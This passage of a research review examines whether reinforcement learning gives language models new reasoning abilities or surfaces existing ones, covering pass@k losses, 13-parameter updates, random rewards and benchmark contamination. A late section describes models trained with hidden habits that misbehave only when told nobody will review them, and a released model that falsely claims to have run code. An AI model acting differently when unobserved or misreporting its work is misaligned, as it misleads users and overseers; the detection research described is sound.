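Where a trained model fell behind its base model, training had improved results on some hard problems and worsened them on others. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 tries. After training, one model solved the first in 105 of 128 tries and the second in none. Of the 1,060 problems, 33 were solved at least once by the base model but never by that trained model. Without those 33, the trained model would have stayed ahead.

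This might only mean that the trained model makes fewer lucky guesses. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) reports that training made answers less varied in every comparison. In one of Yang's experiments, the base model gave an average of 18.2 different answers to a problem, and the trained models gave about four. A model that tries 18 answers has more chances to get the right one by accident, so it could score higher at large $k$ without reasoning better.

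Luck doesn't explain all the losses, though. Yang obtained complete correct solutions from the base model for nine problems that one trained model could no longer solve. He then gave the trained model the first part of each solution and let it continue. Given 128 tokens of correct reasoning, it never reached the right answer. Even with 4,096 tokens, nearly the whole solution, it succeeded in only 17.2% of its tries. In one case it generated the key step, then text questioning that step, and ended with its usual wrong answer. Training had made the model much less likely to reach solutions that the base model could produce.

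*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends that researchers report such losses alongside the trained model's score. Otherwise, a higher average can hide problems that the base model would have solved with a few more tries.

### Answers within reach

Li and colleagues, who repaired wrong answers by switching off one block of a network, also propose names for the two kinds of success. They call a question realised if the model answers it correctly under its normal procedure, and reachable if a stated search, such as 200 samples at a given temperature, finds the right answer at least once. Whether a question is reachable therefore depends on the search, and a longer search may find an answer that a shorter one missed.

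Layer routing changes which layers of a network run for a given question but leaves the weights alone. Several research groups have designed searches for routes that produce right answers. Li and colleagues first compared these searches with randomly chosen routes, allowing both the same number of tries. The random routes reached at least as many right answers in all 43 combinations of model and task, so the designed searches had contributed nothing beyond the number of tries.

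Some of the tasks were also easy to guess. ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and LogiQA are multiple-choice tests, nearly always with four options, and PIQA has two. GSM8K and DART-Math require a mathematical answer and have no options to choose from. One model reached 100% on ARC-Challenge with 200 random routes, but 200 random guesses per question would almost certainly do the same, so this result is very little evidence of the model's ability.

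The gains also depended on knowing the answers. On ARC-Challenge, picking the right output from 200 random routes raised accuracy by 33.7 points. A majority vote among 16 random routes, which doesn't use the answer key, lowered accuracy by 2 points. Li and colleagues tried six ways of choosing without the key. Typically, five of them did worse than the ordinary model, and the best recovered only 2.2% of the possible gain.

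Ordinary sampling produced a similar gap on problems that are harder to guess. A Llama model with 8 billion weights solved 13.3% of 150 GSM8K problems under its normal procedure. When it answered each problem eight times, at least one answer was right for 44.7% of the problems, while a majority vote was right for 18.7%. Guessing can't easily explain the 44.7%, so the model seems to have more mathematical ability than its score shows. But a user who didn't know the answers could recover only a small part of that ability by taking a majority vote.

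Li and colleagues compared two models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models on 300 questions each from GSM8K and DART-Math, with 200 samples per question. The trained models' normal scores rose in all four comparisons, by 1.7 to 14.7 points, while the reachable share stayed the same or fell. Each base model had already reached every question that its trained version newly got right.

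On DART-Math, a model trained with a method called DAPO had both the largest gain in score and the largest drop in reachable share. Its score rose by 14.7 points (44 questions), while its reachable share fell by 13.3 points (40 questions). Doubling the number of samples didn't recover any of those 40. DART-Math isn't multiple choice, so the drop can't come from fewer lucky guesses among options, though the model may still have lost some accidental successes because its answers were less varied.

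The base model already had more than a remote chance of solving most of the questions that training made it solve reliably. Among questions that the base model normally got wrong but solved in more than 35% of samples, training fixed 85% to 92%. It is reasonable to say that the base model could already solve those questions, but much less reasonable to say so of a question it solved once in 200 tries, even though both kinds count as reachable.

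### Problems the base model never solved

A trained model that solves problems its base model can't would be better evidence of new ability. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked 265 problems that a base model had failed in all 256 tries. After two passes through the training data, the trained model solved 70 of them at least once in 256 tries. After twenty passes, it solved only 38 of them, and it could no longer solve 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could. It could then solve 597 problems in total, fewer than the base model.

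The 70 new successes are hard to interpret because many could be due to chance. A model with a 0.1% success rate on a problem has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. If the base model had that rate on all 265 problems, a second batch of 256 tries without any training would solve about 60 of them. The number of right answers on each problem helps distinguish improvement from luck, since one success in 256 tries is much easier to get by luck than thirty. Some of the losses are easier to interpret, because the base model had solved 32 of the lost problems at least five times each. A model that kept the same success rate would rarely fail all 256 tries on such a problem.

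*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that short training had mostly taught a small Qwen model to put its answers in the required format. The share of answers that were both right and correctly formatted rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, while accuracy regardless of format changed much less. Strengthening the same internal features in the base model, without training it, raised that share to 19.2%. Longer training might still add something.

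Du and colleagues then trained the model for 2,000 more steps, and its accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Better formatting can't explain that increase, which they call a modest gain in reasoning. But a model can improve this much by becoming more reliable on problems it sometimes solved before. In an experiment on another model, they examined 29 problems that the base model got wrong when it always chose the most probable token, but that the trained model got right. When they sampled the base model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29 at least once, with an average success rate of 23.5% per try.

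Another group has argued that much longer training on varied tasks does extend what a model can solve. Its model, ProRL, is one of the two small models whose curves crossed in Yang's test on new problems. ProRL solved about 11 problems that the base model had failed in all 128 tries, but it failed 33 that the base model had solved. Even if all 11 reflect new abilities, it lost more problems than it gained.

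In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to get around the problem of groups in which every answer is wrong. They sampled a model up to 256 times per problem to find the limit of what it could solve. A teacher model then wrote solutions to ten problems that the first model solved only after many tries and ten that it didn't solve at all. They trained the first model on those solutions, then used ordinary reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty, and repeated the process three times.

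Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points across five starting models and three mathematics benchmarks, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary reinforcement learning. So the trained models could solve some problems that the starting models could not solve in 256 tries. More varied guessing could account for part of the gain on AIME problems, though, because 256 uniform random guesses would have a 23% chance of including the correct answer.

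The new ability didn't come from rewards alone, because the teacher had also supplied worked solutions. There were only about 60, all for training problems, so they can't have contained the test answers. But they could have taught the model a method, or habits such as checking its work and trying another approach. Training a copy of the model on these solutions without reinforcement learning would show how much they contributed.

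Other experiments fit this explanation. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning beat its base model at every $k$ they tested. Yang trained five copies of one small model, four with reinforcement learning and one on written solutions, and gave them up to 4,096 tries at each of 3,000 new problems. The four trained with reinforcement learning fell behind the base model after roughly 200 tries, although only one of these crossings passed his full test. The copy trained on written solutions stayed ahead of the base model throughout and had solved 24 more problems at 4,096 tries.

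In these experiments, reinforcement learning alone mostly made models more reliable at producing answers that the base model could already find within a few hundred tries. The clearest new abilities appeared when someone also provided solutions. But the added reliability does change what the model can do for a user who has no answer key, because the trained model often gives the right answer first. With the base model, someone has to recognise the one right answer among many wrong ones.

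### Choosing among many models with hindsight

Using an answer key to select from many answers can make a group of models look much more capable than any of its members. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 16 benchmarks, with ten tries per question. According to the paper's subtitle, benchmarks miss 82% of model performance. Most of the authors work at Martian, which develops software for choosing between models.

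They first asked how well a user would do by sending each question to the model with the highest success rate on it. Choosing the model with the best results in ten tries would favour lucky models, so they estimated and removed that effect. After this correction, the average score rose from 82.4% for the best single model on each benchmark to 88.8%, and errors fell by an average of 54% per benchmark. To get this improvement, the user would have to know which model is best for each question before asking it.

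The 82% figure also assumes a free and perfect judge, who sees ten answers from every model and picks a correct one if there is one. The 82% is the average reduction in errors. The average score rises by 12.8 points, to 95.2%.

On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions with four options, the best single model scored 94%. When each of the 21 models answered once and a perfect judge picked the correct answer if any model gave it, the score was 100%. Twenty-one independent random guessers would score 99.8% under the same rule, so the 100% is no evidence of additional scientific knowledge.

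Guessing is a poor explanation for the gains on tasks that require long series of actions on a computer. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the best model scored 40.8%, but on 74.2% of tasks, at least one of the 210 attempts succeeded. Different models, or different attempts by the same model, evidently solved different tasks. A company would need a reliable automatic check to tell which attempts had worked, and making all 210 would cost about 47 times as much as running the best model once.

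## Training updates too small to hold the skill

One way to find out whether training added an ability is to limit how much the training can change. If a model gets much better after a change of a few bytes, those bytes can hardly contain the skill, so most of it must have been in the model already. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. They report that a Qwen2.5 model with 7.6 billion weights then solved 91% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K.

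### Thirteen numbers

Each layer of a network contains large matrices of weights. LoRA, a common way to train a model with fewer resources, leaves a weight matrix $W$ unchanged and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a Llama model with 8 billion weights, even the smallest version of LoRA has about 3 million trainable numbers.

Morris and colleagues' method, TinyLoRA, first splits $W$ into simple patterns ordered by strength (a standard technique called singular value decomposition) and keeps the strongest few, which it writes as $U\Sigma V^\top$. The new matrix is

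$$W' = W + U\Sigma\left(\sum_{i} v_i P_i\right)V^\top$$

The $P_i$ are small, fixed random matrices, and training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$. Many parts of the network share the same $v_i$, so training adjusts just 13 numbers, each of which affects many matrices at once. The researchers trained these numbers with GRPO, the form of reinforcement learning described earlier, using three passes through about 7,500 problems and four answers per problem.

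Each of the 13 numbers takes 16 bits, so the whole update is 208 bits, as much as 26 letters of plain text. Solving the problems takes English, arithmetic and facts such as how many eggs are in a dozen, and that knowledge would not fit in 208 bits. The update can't be a list of answers either, since 208 bits spread over the 1,319 test problems is 0.16 bits each. The random matrices contain no arithmetic, and $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from the model's own weights. The researchers picked the best of seven learning rates for each update size, which adds less than 3 bits. The length of training doesn't matter, because whatever it found had to fit into the 13 numbers.

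The argument is sound about information, but the sentence "Carry tens to next column." is also 26 bytes long. A child who can add single digits and understands tens and units might hear it and add 27 and 35 correctly for the first time. She already had nearly all the information she needed, yet most people would say that she had learned something. A tiny update therefore shows that a model had the ingredients of a skill, but not that it could already combine them. The Qwen model's results before training are more direct evidence, because it already solved most of the problems.

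### How much the training added

It is unclear how many problems the model solved before training. The text of Morris and colleagues' paper gives the untrained score as 76%, which makes the gain 15 points. Their results table gives 88.2% before training and 91.8% after, a gain of only 3.6 points. The same table gives 76.0% for a smaller Qwen model with 3 billion weights, so the text may quote the wrong model's score, or the 76% and 88.2% figures may come from different prompts. The table's untrained scores come from another paper, so even the 3.6-point gain could partly reflect a difference in testing. The Weekly Kaitchup's newsletter article *LoRA but with Only 13 Parameters??* describes the result as a rise from about 88% to 91% and calls the experiments "interesting but incomplete".

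The gains on harder problems are larger, though this comparison uses the same borrowed scores for the untrained model and for full training.

| Numbers trained | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 64.6% | 3.3% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 16.0% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 16.7% | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 78.2% | 20.0% | 55.2% |

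On average, 13 numbers gave about two-thirds of the improvement that came from training every weight. (AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the rise there amounts to about four more correct answers.)

Some of the gain may come from learning the answer format. The reward required an exact match, so a correct result in the wrong form scored nothing. In the last section's experiment on a small Qwen model, short reinforcement learning had mostly taught format. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer answers. They don't report how many of the model's answers before this training were wrong only in format, which re-marking with a more tolerant program would show. The model had already had instruction training, so format probably doesn't explain the whole gain, but there are only 3.6 points to explain.

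The model may also have seen the questions during training. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen models may have been trained on similar examples, and other experiments support this suspicion. If the model had memorised solutions, the counting argument would still hold, since those solutions would also have been in the model before the update. But the conclusion would be that the model already remembered particular problems, not that it already had the skill.

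Llama models need about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and they barely improve with fewer than five. One Llama model reached 85% on GSM8K with 500 trained numbers. Those take up only a kilobyte, far too little to hold English and arithmetic, so the argument doesn't depend on Qwen. The Weekly Kaitchup, which questions whether the result is "just Qwen, again", says the main point seems to hold for Llama too.

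Larger Qwen2.5 models needed fewer trained numbers than smaller ones to reach 95% of their best performance. We would expect this if larger models already have more of the skill, but it could also be because each trained number changes more weights in a larger model.

### Why imitation needed larger updates

Morris and colleagues also trained the same model by imitation, in which it learns to predict worked solutions token by token. It scored 83% with an update of 13 numbers and 84% with 120, compared with 91% and 95% for reinforcement learning. Imitation needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. If the untrained score really was 88.2%, the small imitation updates lowered it.

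This seems to count against the claim that the skill was already in the model, since showing a model good solutions ought to bring the skill out as well as rewarding it does. Morris and colleagues argue that imitation has to store too much information. A worked solution contains names, phrasing and layout as well as a method, and training penalises the model for failing to predict any of them, without marking which parts matter. In reinforcement learning, four answers to a problem provide at most four bits of reward. Features that don't affect correctness appear in right and wrong answers alike, so their influence cancels out over many samples, and training can adjust the 13 parameters towards whatever makes answers correct.

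Another possible reason is that the worked solutions were not in the model's own words. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They first trained a teacher with an ordinary LoRA update, then trained a student from the same base model with TinyLoRA. The student wrote its own answers and the teacher gave feedback on every token. On mathematics, this produced rewards about 10% higher than direct reinforcement learning with an equally small update.

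Feedback on every token contains far more information than one reward per answer, so the amount of information can't be the whole reason imitation failed. It probably matters whose text the model learns from. The comparison is indirect, because Zhu and colleagues used a newer Qwen model and did not test ordinary imitation at this size.

The size of an update reflects everything the training has to change, including wording, so a small update is good evidence that the information was already in the model, but a large one is only weak evidence that it wasn't.

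### The opposite conclusion from small updates

Zhu and colleagues draw a different conclusion from their small updates, namely that training gave the model new capabilities. They rely on the fact that a small update can't memorise its training questions. If it nevertheless does well on them, it must have picked up something that also works on new questions from the same source. With many sampled answers per question, their guarantee is approximately

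$$\text{accuracy on new questions} \ge \text{training accuracy} - \sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

where $C$ is the size of the update in bits, $m$ is the number of training questions and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. For a 208-bit update, 7,500 questions and $\delta = 0.05$, the square root is about 0.10. A model with 95% accuracy in training would then get at least about 85% on new questions. With 3 million trained numbers of 16 bits each, the square root is about 47, and the guarantee says only that accuracy is above some negative number.

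Zhu and colleagues tested mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. In all four, the guaranteed accuracy was 9% to 51% higher than the base model's measured accuracy, so the improvement was real and general. But the formula contains no term for what the model could do beforehand, and it would give the same guarantee if the update had only taught the model to put its answers in the required form. Two of the four tasks rejected answers that lacked special markers, so the base model may have lost marks for formatting.

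The two papers could both be right, depending on what "capability" means. The small update created a capability if the word means something a model does reliably, but it can have added only a little if the word means information that the model contains.

### The shortest program for a task

The second meaning has an exact definition. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define the complexity of a task, $C(T_\delta)$, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a score of $\delta$ on it. They then let the program use a model's weights $\theta$ without counting their length, which gives $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$. The information that the model holds about the task is the difference:

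$$I(T_\delta;\theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$$

Suppose the shortest stand-alone program that solves 90% of school mathematics problems is a billion bits long, but a program that can call the model needs only 5,000 bits. The model then contains all but 5,000 of the billion bits. If a very short program can do the task without the model, such as one that answers "yes" to everything, a small update doesn't show that the model already had the skill, because the update itself could hold the whole skill.

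Like the answer to the waterfall argument, this definition credits a model with what it saves the user. But the definition counts only the length of a program, not how long the program takes to run. The rules of chess are short and determine every best move, so perfect chess has low complexity. By this definition, no model can hold much information about perfect chess, however much time the model saves.

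Nobody can calculate these lengths exactly. Experiments can only set upper limits, because a working program shows that the shortest one is no longer than it is. Proving that nothing shorter works would require checking all the shorter programs, and some of them run forever, with no general way to tell which. Estimating the difference also requires a lower limit on the first term, which would mean proving that no short stand-alone program can solve word problems. Vergara-Browne and colleagues never measured the first term. It is very plausible to assume that it is large, since decades of programming have produced no such program.

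They did measure upper limits for the second term, using three open models and several ways of making short programs. Some programs contained a compressed prompt with examples, some contained compressed training data and repeated the training, and others contained a small set of trained weights. With a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, Olmo3-32B solved 72.2% of GSM8K. None of the untrained base models had scored above 29.6%. A 3,992-bit program raised a smaller Olmo3 model's English-to-French score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which compares translations with human ones.

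These lengths include the Python script, which took about 2,000 to 8,400 bits depending on the method, but not standard software libraries. Counted the same way, Morris and colleagues' update would be thousands of bits long, and most of that would be code to apply the 13 numbers.

The best evidence that the short programs didn't supply the skill is a control experiment in which Vergara-Browne and colleagues ran the same methods on an Olmo3-7B network with random weights. The best result on GSM8K was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% for the base model. On a test of following instructions, the random network reached 26.6%, so a program can pass that much of the test without a useful model, perhaps because even nonsense can obey a rule such as "do not use commas".

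### Before and after post-training

The length of the program depends heavily on the model's stage of development. Vergara-Browne and colleagues needed about 5 million bits to reach the Olmo3-7B base model's best GSM8K score. After post-training (the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason), programs longer than about 10,000 bits barely improved the score. For a smaller model, SmolLM3, post-training also raised the best score from 58.4% to 82.8%.

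They take the common claim that post-training only brings knowledge to the surface to mean that the base model can already reach a good score, but only with a long program, which post-training shortens enormously. However, both models' post-training included material from the GSM8K training set, so some of the shortening on this task may come from practice on similar problems.

Morris and colleagues began with a model that had already been post-trained, so their 208-bit update is evidence about that model. It doesn't show that a similar update would have been enough for the base model, or that the base model had the same skill.

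An upper limit can also be far too high. The SmolLM3 base model reached its best score only with 50 billion bits, roughly the size of a complete set of new weights. Those weights can be recomputed from the old weights, the training data and the training script. A program that included the compressed data, about 30 million bits, and repeated the training exactly should therefore do as well at less than a thousandth of the length. The 50 billion bits are thus a poor measure of how much the model had to learn.

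### The cost of each label

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* avoids the search for the shortest program by measuring what a given training run absorbs. Before the model learns from each labelled example, the researcher records how badly it predicted the label. If the model gave the right label a probability $p$, the cost is $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a probability of 50% costs 1 bit and certainty costs nothing. After training, she measures the average cost on new examples. The Excess Description Length (EDL) is

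$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - n L_{\text{test}}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the cost of the $i$th label just before the model learned from it, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the final average on the test set.

Suppose the three labels in a small training set take 1, 0.5 and 0.2 bits to encode, or 1.7 bits in total, and the final test loss is 0.1 bits per label. Encoding three similar labels with the finished model would take 0.3 bits, so the EDL is 1.4 bits. If the labels were coin flips, each would take about 1 bit to encode, as would each new label after training, so the EDL would be about zero even if the model had memorised every training label.

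Eliciting a skill and teaching one may produce different patterns in EDL as the training set grows. A model that already has the skill only has to learn what kind of answer is expected. The expected answer to "What is 2 + 2?" could be "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem", and one example may be enough to show which. If the first label takes 1 bit to encode, each later label takes 0.1 bits, and the final loss is 0.1 bits per label, the total EDL is 0.9 bits for both three examples and ten, so the EDL per example falls from 0.3 bits to 0.09.

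A model that lacks the skill may learn nothing general from the first three examples, which gives an EDL of zero. Suppose that with ten examples, the first six labels take 1 bit each to encode, the other four take 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 bits, and the final loss is 0.1 bits. The EDL is then 5.9 bits, so it has risen from zero to 0.59 bits per example.

According to the paper, these patterns appeared in companion experiments on several families of models. In one test, the researchers first taught a model a related skill, such as multiplication written with the usual symbol, and then trained it on the target task. Learning that task now took 10 to 100 times less information. This is a strong check because the researchers had taught the model the related skill themselves, so they knew it was present.

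The experiments also suggested how much each trained number can hold before small updates perform worse than full training. The limit was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per number for eliciting a skill and more than 1 bit for teaching one. If the lower range applied to Morris and colleagues' imitation training, 13 numbers could hold at most 1.3 bits before performance dropped, which fits their finding that imitation needed more numbers. But the limits come from other models and tasks, and the paper has no theory that predicts them.

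EDL can't be applied directly to the 13-parameter result, because the theory so far covers only training on labelled examples, not reinforcement learning. EDL also depends on the training method, so a different learning rate can change it. A new skill can also look like one the model already had, because the model may first learn how to format its answers. The EDL per example then drops for a while, as it does when the model already has the skill.

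### No line between eliciting and teaching

None of these measures has a natural cutoff between eliciting a skill and teaching it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues ask whether a 1,000-bit program that reaches 90% would count as superficial, but they don't set a limit because they see no principled way to choose one. A model may also have part of a skill. A child who can add but not carry needs one sentence of instruction, a child who can only count needs several lessons, and other children fall somewhere in between.

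A researcher can still compare two models to see which needs less training. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) use this comparison to look for hidden habits, not abilities. They trained five copies of a Qwen model to behave badly, for instance by leaving out obvious dangers, but only when told in the instructions that nobody would review the answers. For each copy, they also trained a control that always behaved well. When they tried ten prompting tricks, they could not tell the two kinds apart.

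The researchers then trained every model on open examples of the bad behaviour, without the instructions that set it off, updating only a random 5% of the parameters. For all five behaviours, the model with the hidden habit picked it up more strongly than its control. When they updated far fewer parameters, neither model learned anything, and with too many, both learned it and the gap closed. Most habits showed up best with 3% to 10% of the parameters, but one, leaving a task unfinished, needed 10% to 50%. Someone who tried only one size could have concluded that neither model had the habit, or that both did.

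Kane and colleagues also tried the method on a released model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. They had no control model, so they compared behaviours within the same model. When trained with 5% of the trainable parameters, the model reached 64% of the level of false claims it showed after unrestricted training. For angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, the figure was zero. This fits an earlier search that found prompts that produced the false claims but none that produced the other two behaviours. But developers usually train models not to recommend drugs, and that training could slow the learning of this behaviour whether or not the model had a hidden tendency towards it. A second model with the same safety training and no habit of inventing results would be a better control.

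## Training that cannot supply the answer: random rewards and unrelated facts

An update of 13 numbers holds very little information, but that information could still help the model answer. If a model improved after training that contained no information about the answers, that would be better evidence that it already had the ability. Researchers have tried rewarding a model's answers at random, and retraining a model on facts unrelated to those in the test.

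### Rewards by coin flip

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. Every answer had a 50% chance of a reward, whether it was right or wrong. After 300 training steps, the model's score on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, had risen from 49.4% to 70.8%. Training with rewards for correct answers raised it to 78.5%.

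The researchers also tried rewarding any answer that the model put in the required box, and rewarding only a wrong answer that the model often gave.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) | Gain on AIME 2024 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 | 15.3 |
| A common wrong answer | 24.1 | 10.2 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 | 10.2 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 | 10.3 |

The wrong answers may have contained some useful information, since many were close to the right ones, but the coin flips contained none. On average, random rewards don't favour correct answers, even in a model that is usually right. Most of the rewarded answers would be correct, but so would most of the unrewarded ones, and GRPO makes those less probable, which cancels the effect of the rewards.

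Shao and colleagues took the result as further evidence that reinforcement learning, at least on the scale common in open research, triggers reasoning abilities the model already has rather than teaching it new ones. A random reward can't teach a model how to solve a problem, so whatever produced the extra right answers must have come from the model or the prompts. But we can't tell from this whether the model had skill at mathematics, a habit that suited the test, or a memory of the answers.

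The gains also depended heavily on the model and the test. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models and sometimes made them worse. On AIME 2025, which contains questions written after the models' training data ended, every reward except the one for correct answers changed the Qwen model's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. The test has only 30 problems, so 4.5 points is little more than one extra right answer.

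### A low starting score

Before this training, 65% of the Qwen model's answers to MATH-500 contained Python code, although it had no way to run any. It wrote a program and then predicted its output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and those without code 28.0%. Random rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90%.

To find out whether the code mattered, Shao and colleagues made the untrained model start every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%, a gain about 70% as large as the one from random rewards. The same sentence lowered a Llama model's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. The researchers' web page, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that even a prompt unrelated to the task gave the Qwen model a 19.4% improvement on MATH-500.

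The score of 49.4% therefore depended partly on the test conditions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that Qwen's base models did much worse when the harness put the questions into the official chat template, a format these models had not been trained on. According to the paper, reinforcement learning mostly brought the model up to the score it already reached without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that anyone who claims that training improved a model's reasoning should at least show that the trained model beats the untrained one when the untrained one has a few solved examples in its prompt.

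If this were the full explanation, random rewards would only have removed an obstacle, as a higher token limit does. But a model has solved a problem only if it didn't already know the answer.

### Questions the model could finish

Wu and colleagues suspected that the Qwen models had seen the test during training. They cut the questions short and had the models continue them. One prompt was only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". A Qwen model continued, word for word, "it true that $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power?" and then gave the right answer, 7. A Llama model given the same prompt made up a different question.

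The table shows how often each model, given the first 60% of a question, reproduced the rest exactly. This is a good test because mathematical skill doesn't help with it. Thousands of questions could begin with the same words, and nobody can work out which one an examiner wrote.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
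| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The Qwen model also correctly answered 53.6% of the shortened MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On the newer LiveMathBench, Qwen answered only 2.0% of the shortened questions correctly, so it had evidently seen much of MATH-500 before.

A model may be able to solve a question even if it has seen it before. Shao and colleagues found that the Qwen model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in common benchmark questions, which stored answers can't explain. But when they retold the questions with a different story, the model stopped writing code. It may have learned a method for questions with familiar wording, rather than memorizing the answers or gaining a general ability.

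Wu and colleagues then repeated the random-reward experiment on problems that the model couldn't have memorised. A program generated arithmetic expressions from random numbers, with 5 or 10 steps of calculation each. They used 700 problems of each length for training and 300 for testing. Because the answers were long decimals that the model would rarely get exactly right, the reward for correctness gave partial credit:

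$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|},\,1\right)$$

Here $a$ is the model's answer and $b$ is the correct answer (the paper adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero). If the correct answer is 100, an answer of 101 scores 0.495.

With these rewards, the Qwen model improved steadily and eventually beat the untrained model's best of 16 tries. Random rewards produced no reliable improvement, only small, unstable gains that the paper attributes to learning the format. Rewards that favoured wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance. Wu and colleagues concluded that contamination explains the gains on MATH-500, since a model that was simply good at mathematics should also have gained on new problems.

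That conclusion is a little too strong, because the new problems were also a different kind of problem. Calculating a ten-step expression to many decimal places is not much like working out how many values of $n$ satisfy a condition. Random rewards might bring out a skill that helps with the second task but not the first. New problems in the style of MATH-500 would be a better control. AIME 2025 comes closer to that, and the small gains on it do support Wu and colleagues.

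### How random rewards could bring back memories

Shao and colleagues attribute the rise in a model's score under random rewards to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much an update can change the probability of a token. If random rewards pushed equally in every direction, the score would be expected to wander up and down instead. With the usual limit of 20%, a token that starts at 50% can move freely between 40% and 60%. Above 60%, GRPO ignores rewards for that token but still applies penalties, which push it back down. Below 40%, it ignores penalties but still applies rewards.

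For a token that starts at 85%, the upper limit would be 102%, which no probability can reach. GRPO therefore never pushes the token down for being too high, but pushes it up if it falls below 68%. As a result, random rewards would reinforce whatever the model is already very likely to produce. Wu and colleagues point out that this includes memorised answers.

Experimental results on this explanation are mixed. In Shao and colleagues' main comparison, the steady rise disappeared when they switched clipping off, though some individual runs still improved. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards and found its score often rose without clipping and could fall with it. Clipping was active for at most 0.2% of tokens in their runs, so they argue its effect was too small to guide the training.

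Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of memory inside the network. They first tracked the probabilities a Qwen model assigned to text while it trained on rewards for wrong answers. On MATH-500, the right answers became more probable, but the full text of the problems and answers became less probable. In a Llama model, both became less probable. This suggests that the Qwen model was getting better at retrieving particular answers while getting worse at modelling text in general.

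Yan and colleagues then copied activations from the trained Qwen model into the untrained one, layer by layer, to see where the newly correct answers came from. Copying the output of the MLP blocks restored far more of these answers than copying the attention output. The effect stayed strong up to layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. The same procedure restored very little in Llama. They conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger retrieval of a stored answer and that later layers adapt to it. They also report that scaling certain neurons in this part of the network can strengthen or weaken the effect of contamination on the score.

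The experiment's weak point is its criterion for "leaked" questions. A question counted as leaked if the model got it wrong before the training and right afterwards, but that could also happen if the training had fixed the format of the answer or made the model better at mathematics. The experiment shows where in the network the change took effect, but the evidence that the change was memory retrieval still comes mostly from the shortened questions.

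MinervaMath, one of their benchmarks, doesn't fit that claim well. They chose it and MATH-500 because scores on those two changed most under such rewards, but in Wu and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only one of 272 shortened MinervaMath questions exactly. The model may have seen those questions in another form, or the gain on MinervaMath may have had another cause.

### Whether memory is the whole explanation

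Chen and colleagues dispute that contamination explains everything. They gave random rewards to a Llama model that had already learned to reason from a stronger model's answers. In a run without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but then training became unstable and the score collapsed. A small Qwen mathematics model, which may also have seen the test, did not improve nearly as much. They conclude that a model's strength matters more than contamination.

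The small Qwen model's result shows that having seen a test isn't enough for random rewards to work. The Llama result is weaker evidence that a model can benefit without having seen the test, because Chen and colleagues themselves describe that model's base and teacher as contaminated on MATH-500. The Llama model also wrote long answers under a limit of 8,192 tokens, so its score might have risen simply because it finished more of them.

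Their theory of why strong models benefit has a gap too. Suppose a model writes $G$ answers to a question and $n_c$ of them are right. Compared with ordinary rewards, random rewards reduce the total push towards the right answers by an average of

$$\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}$$

With 16 answers, the loss is 4 if 8 are right and 1.75 if 14 are right. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that random rewards do less damage to a strong model. But the loss is also 1.75 if only 2 are right. In every case, the loss equals the push towards right answers that ordinary rewards would have given, so random rewards give no such push on average. The formula may explain why training is steadier in strong models, but it doesn't explain why their scores go up.

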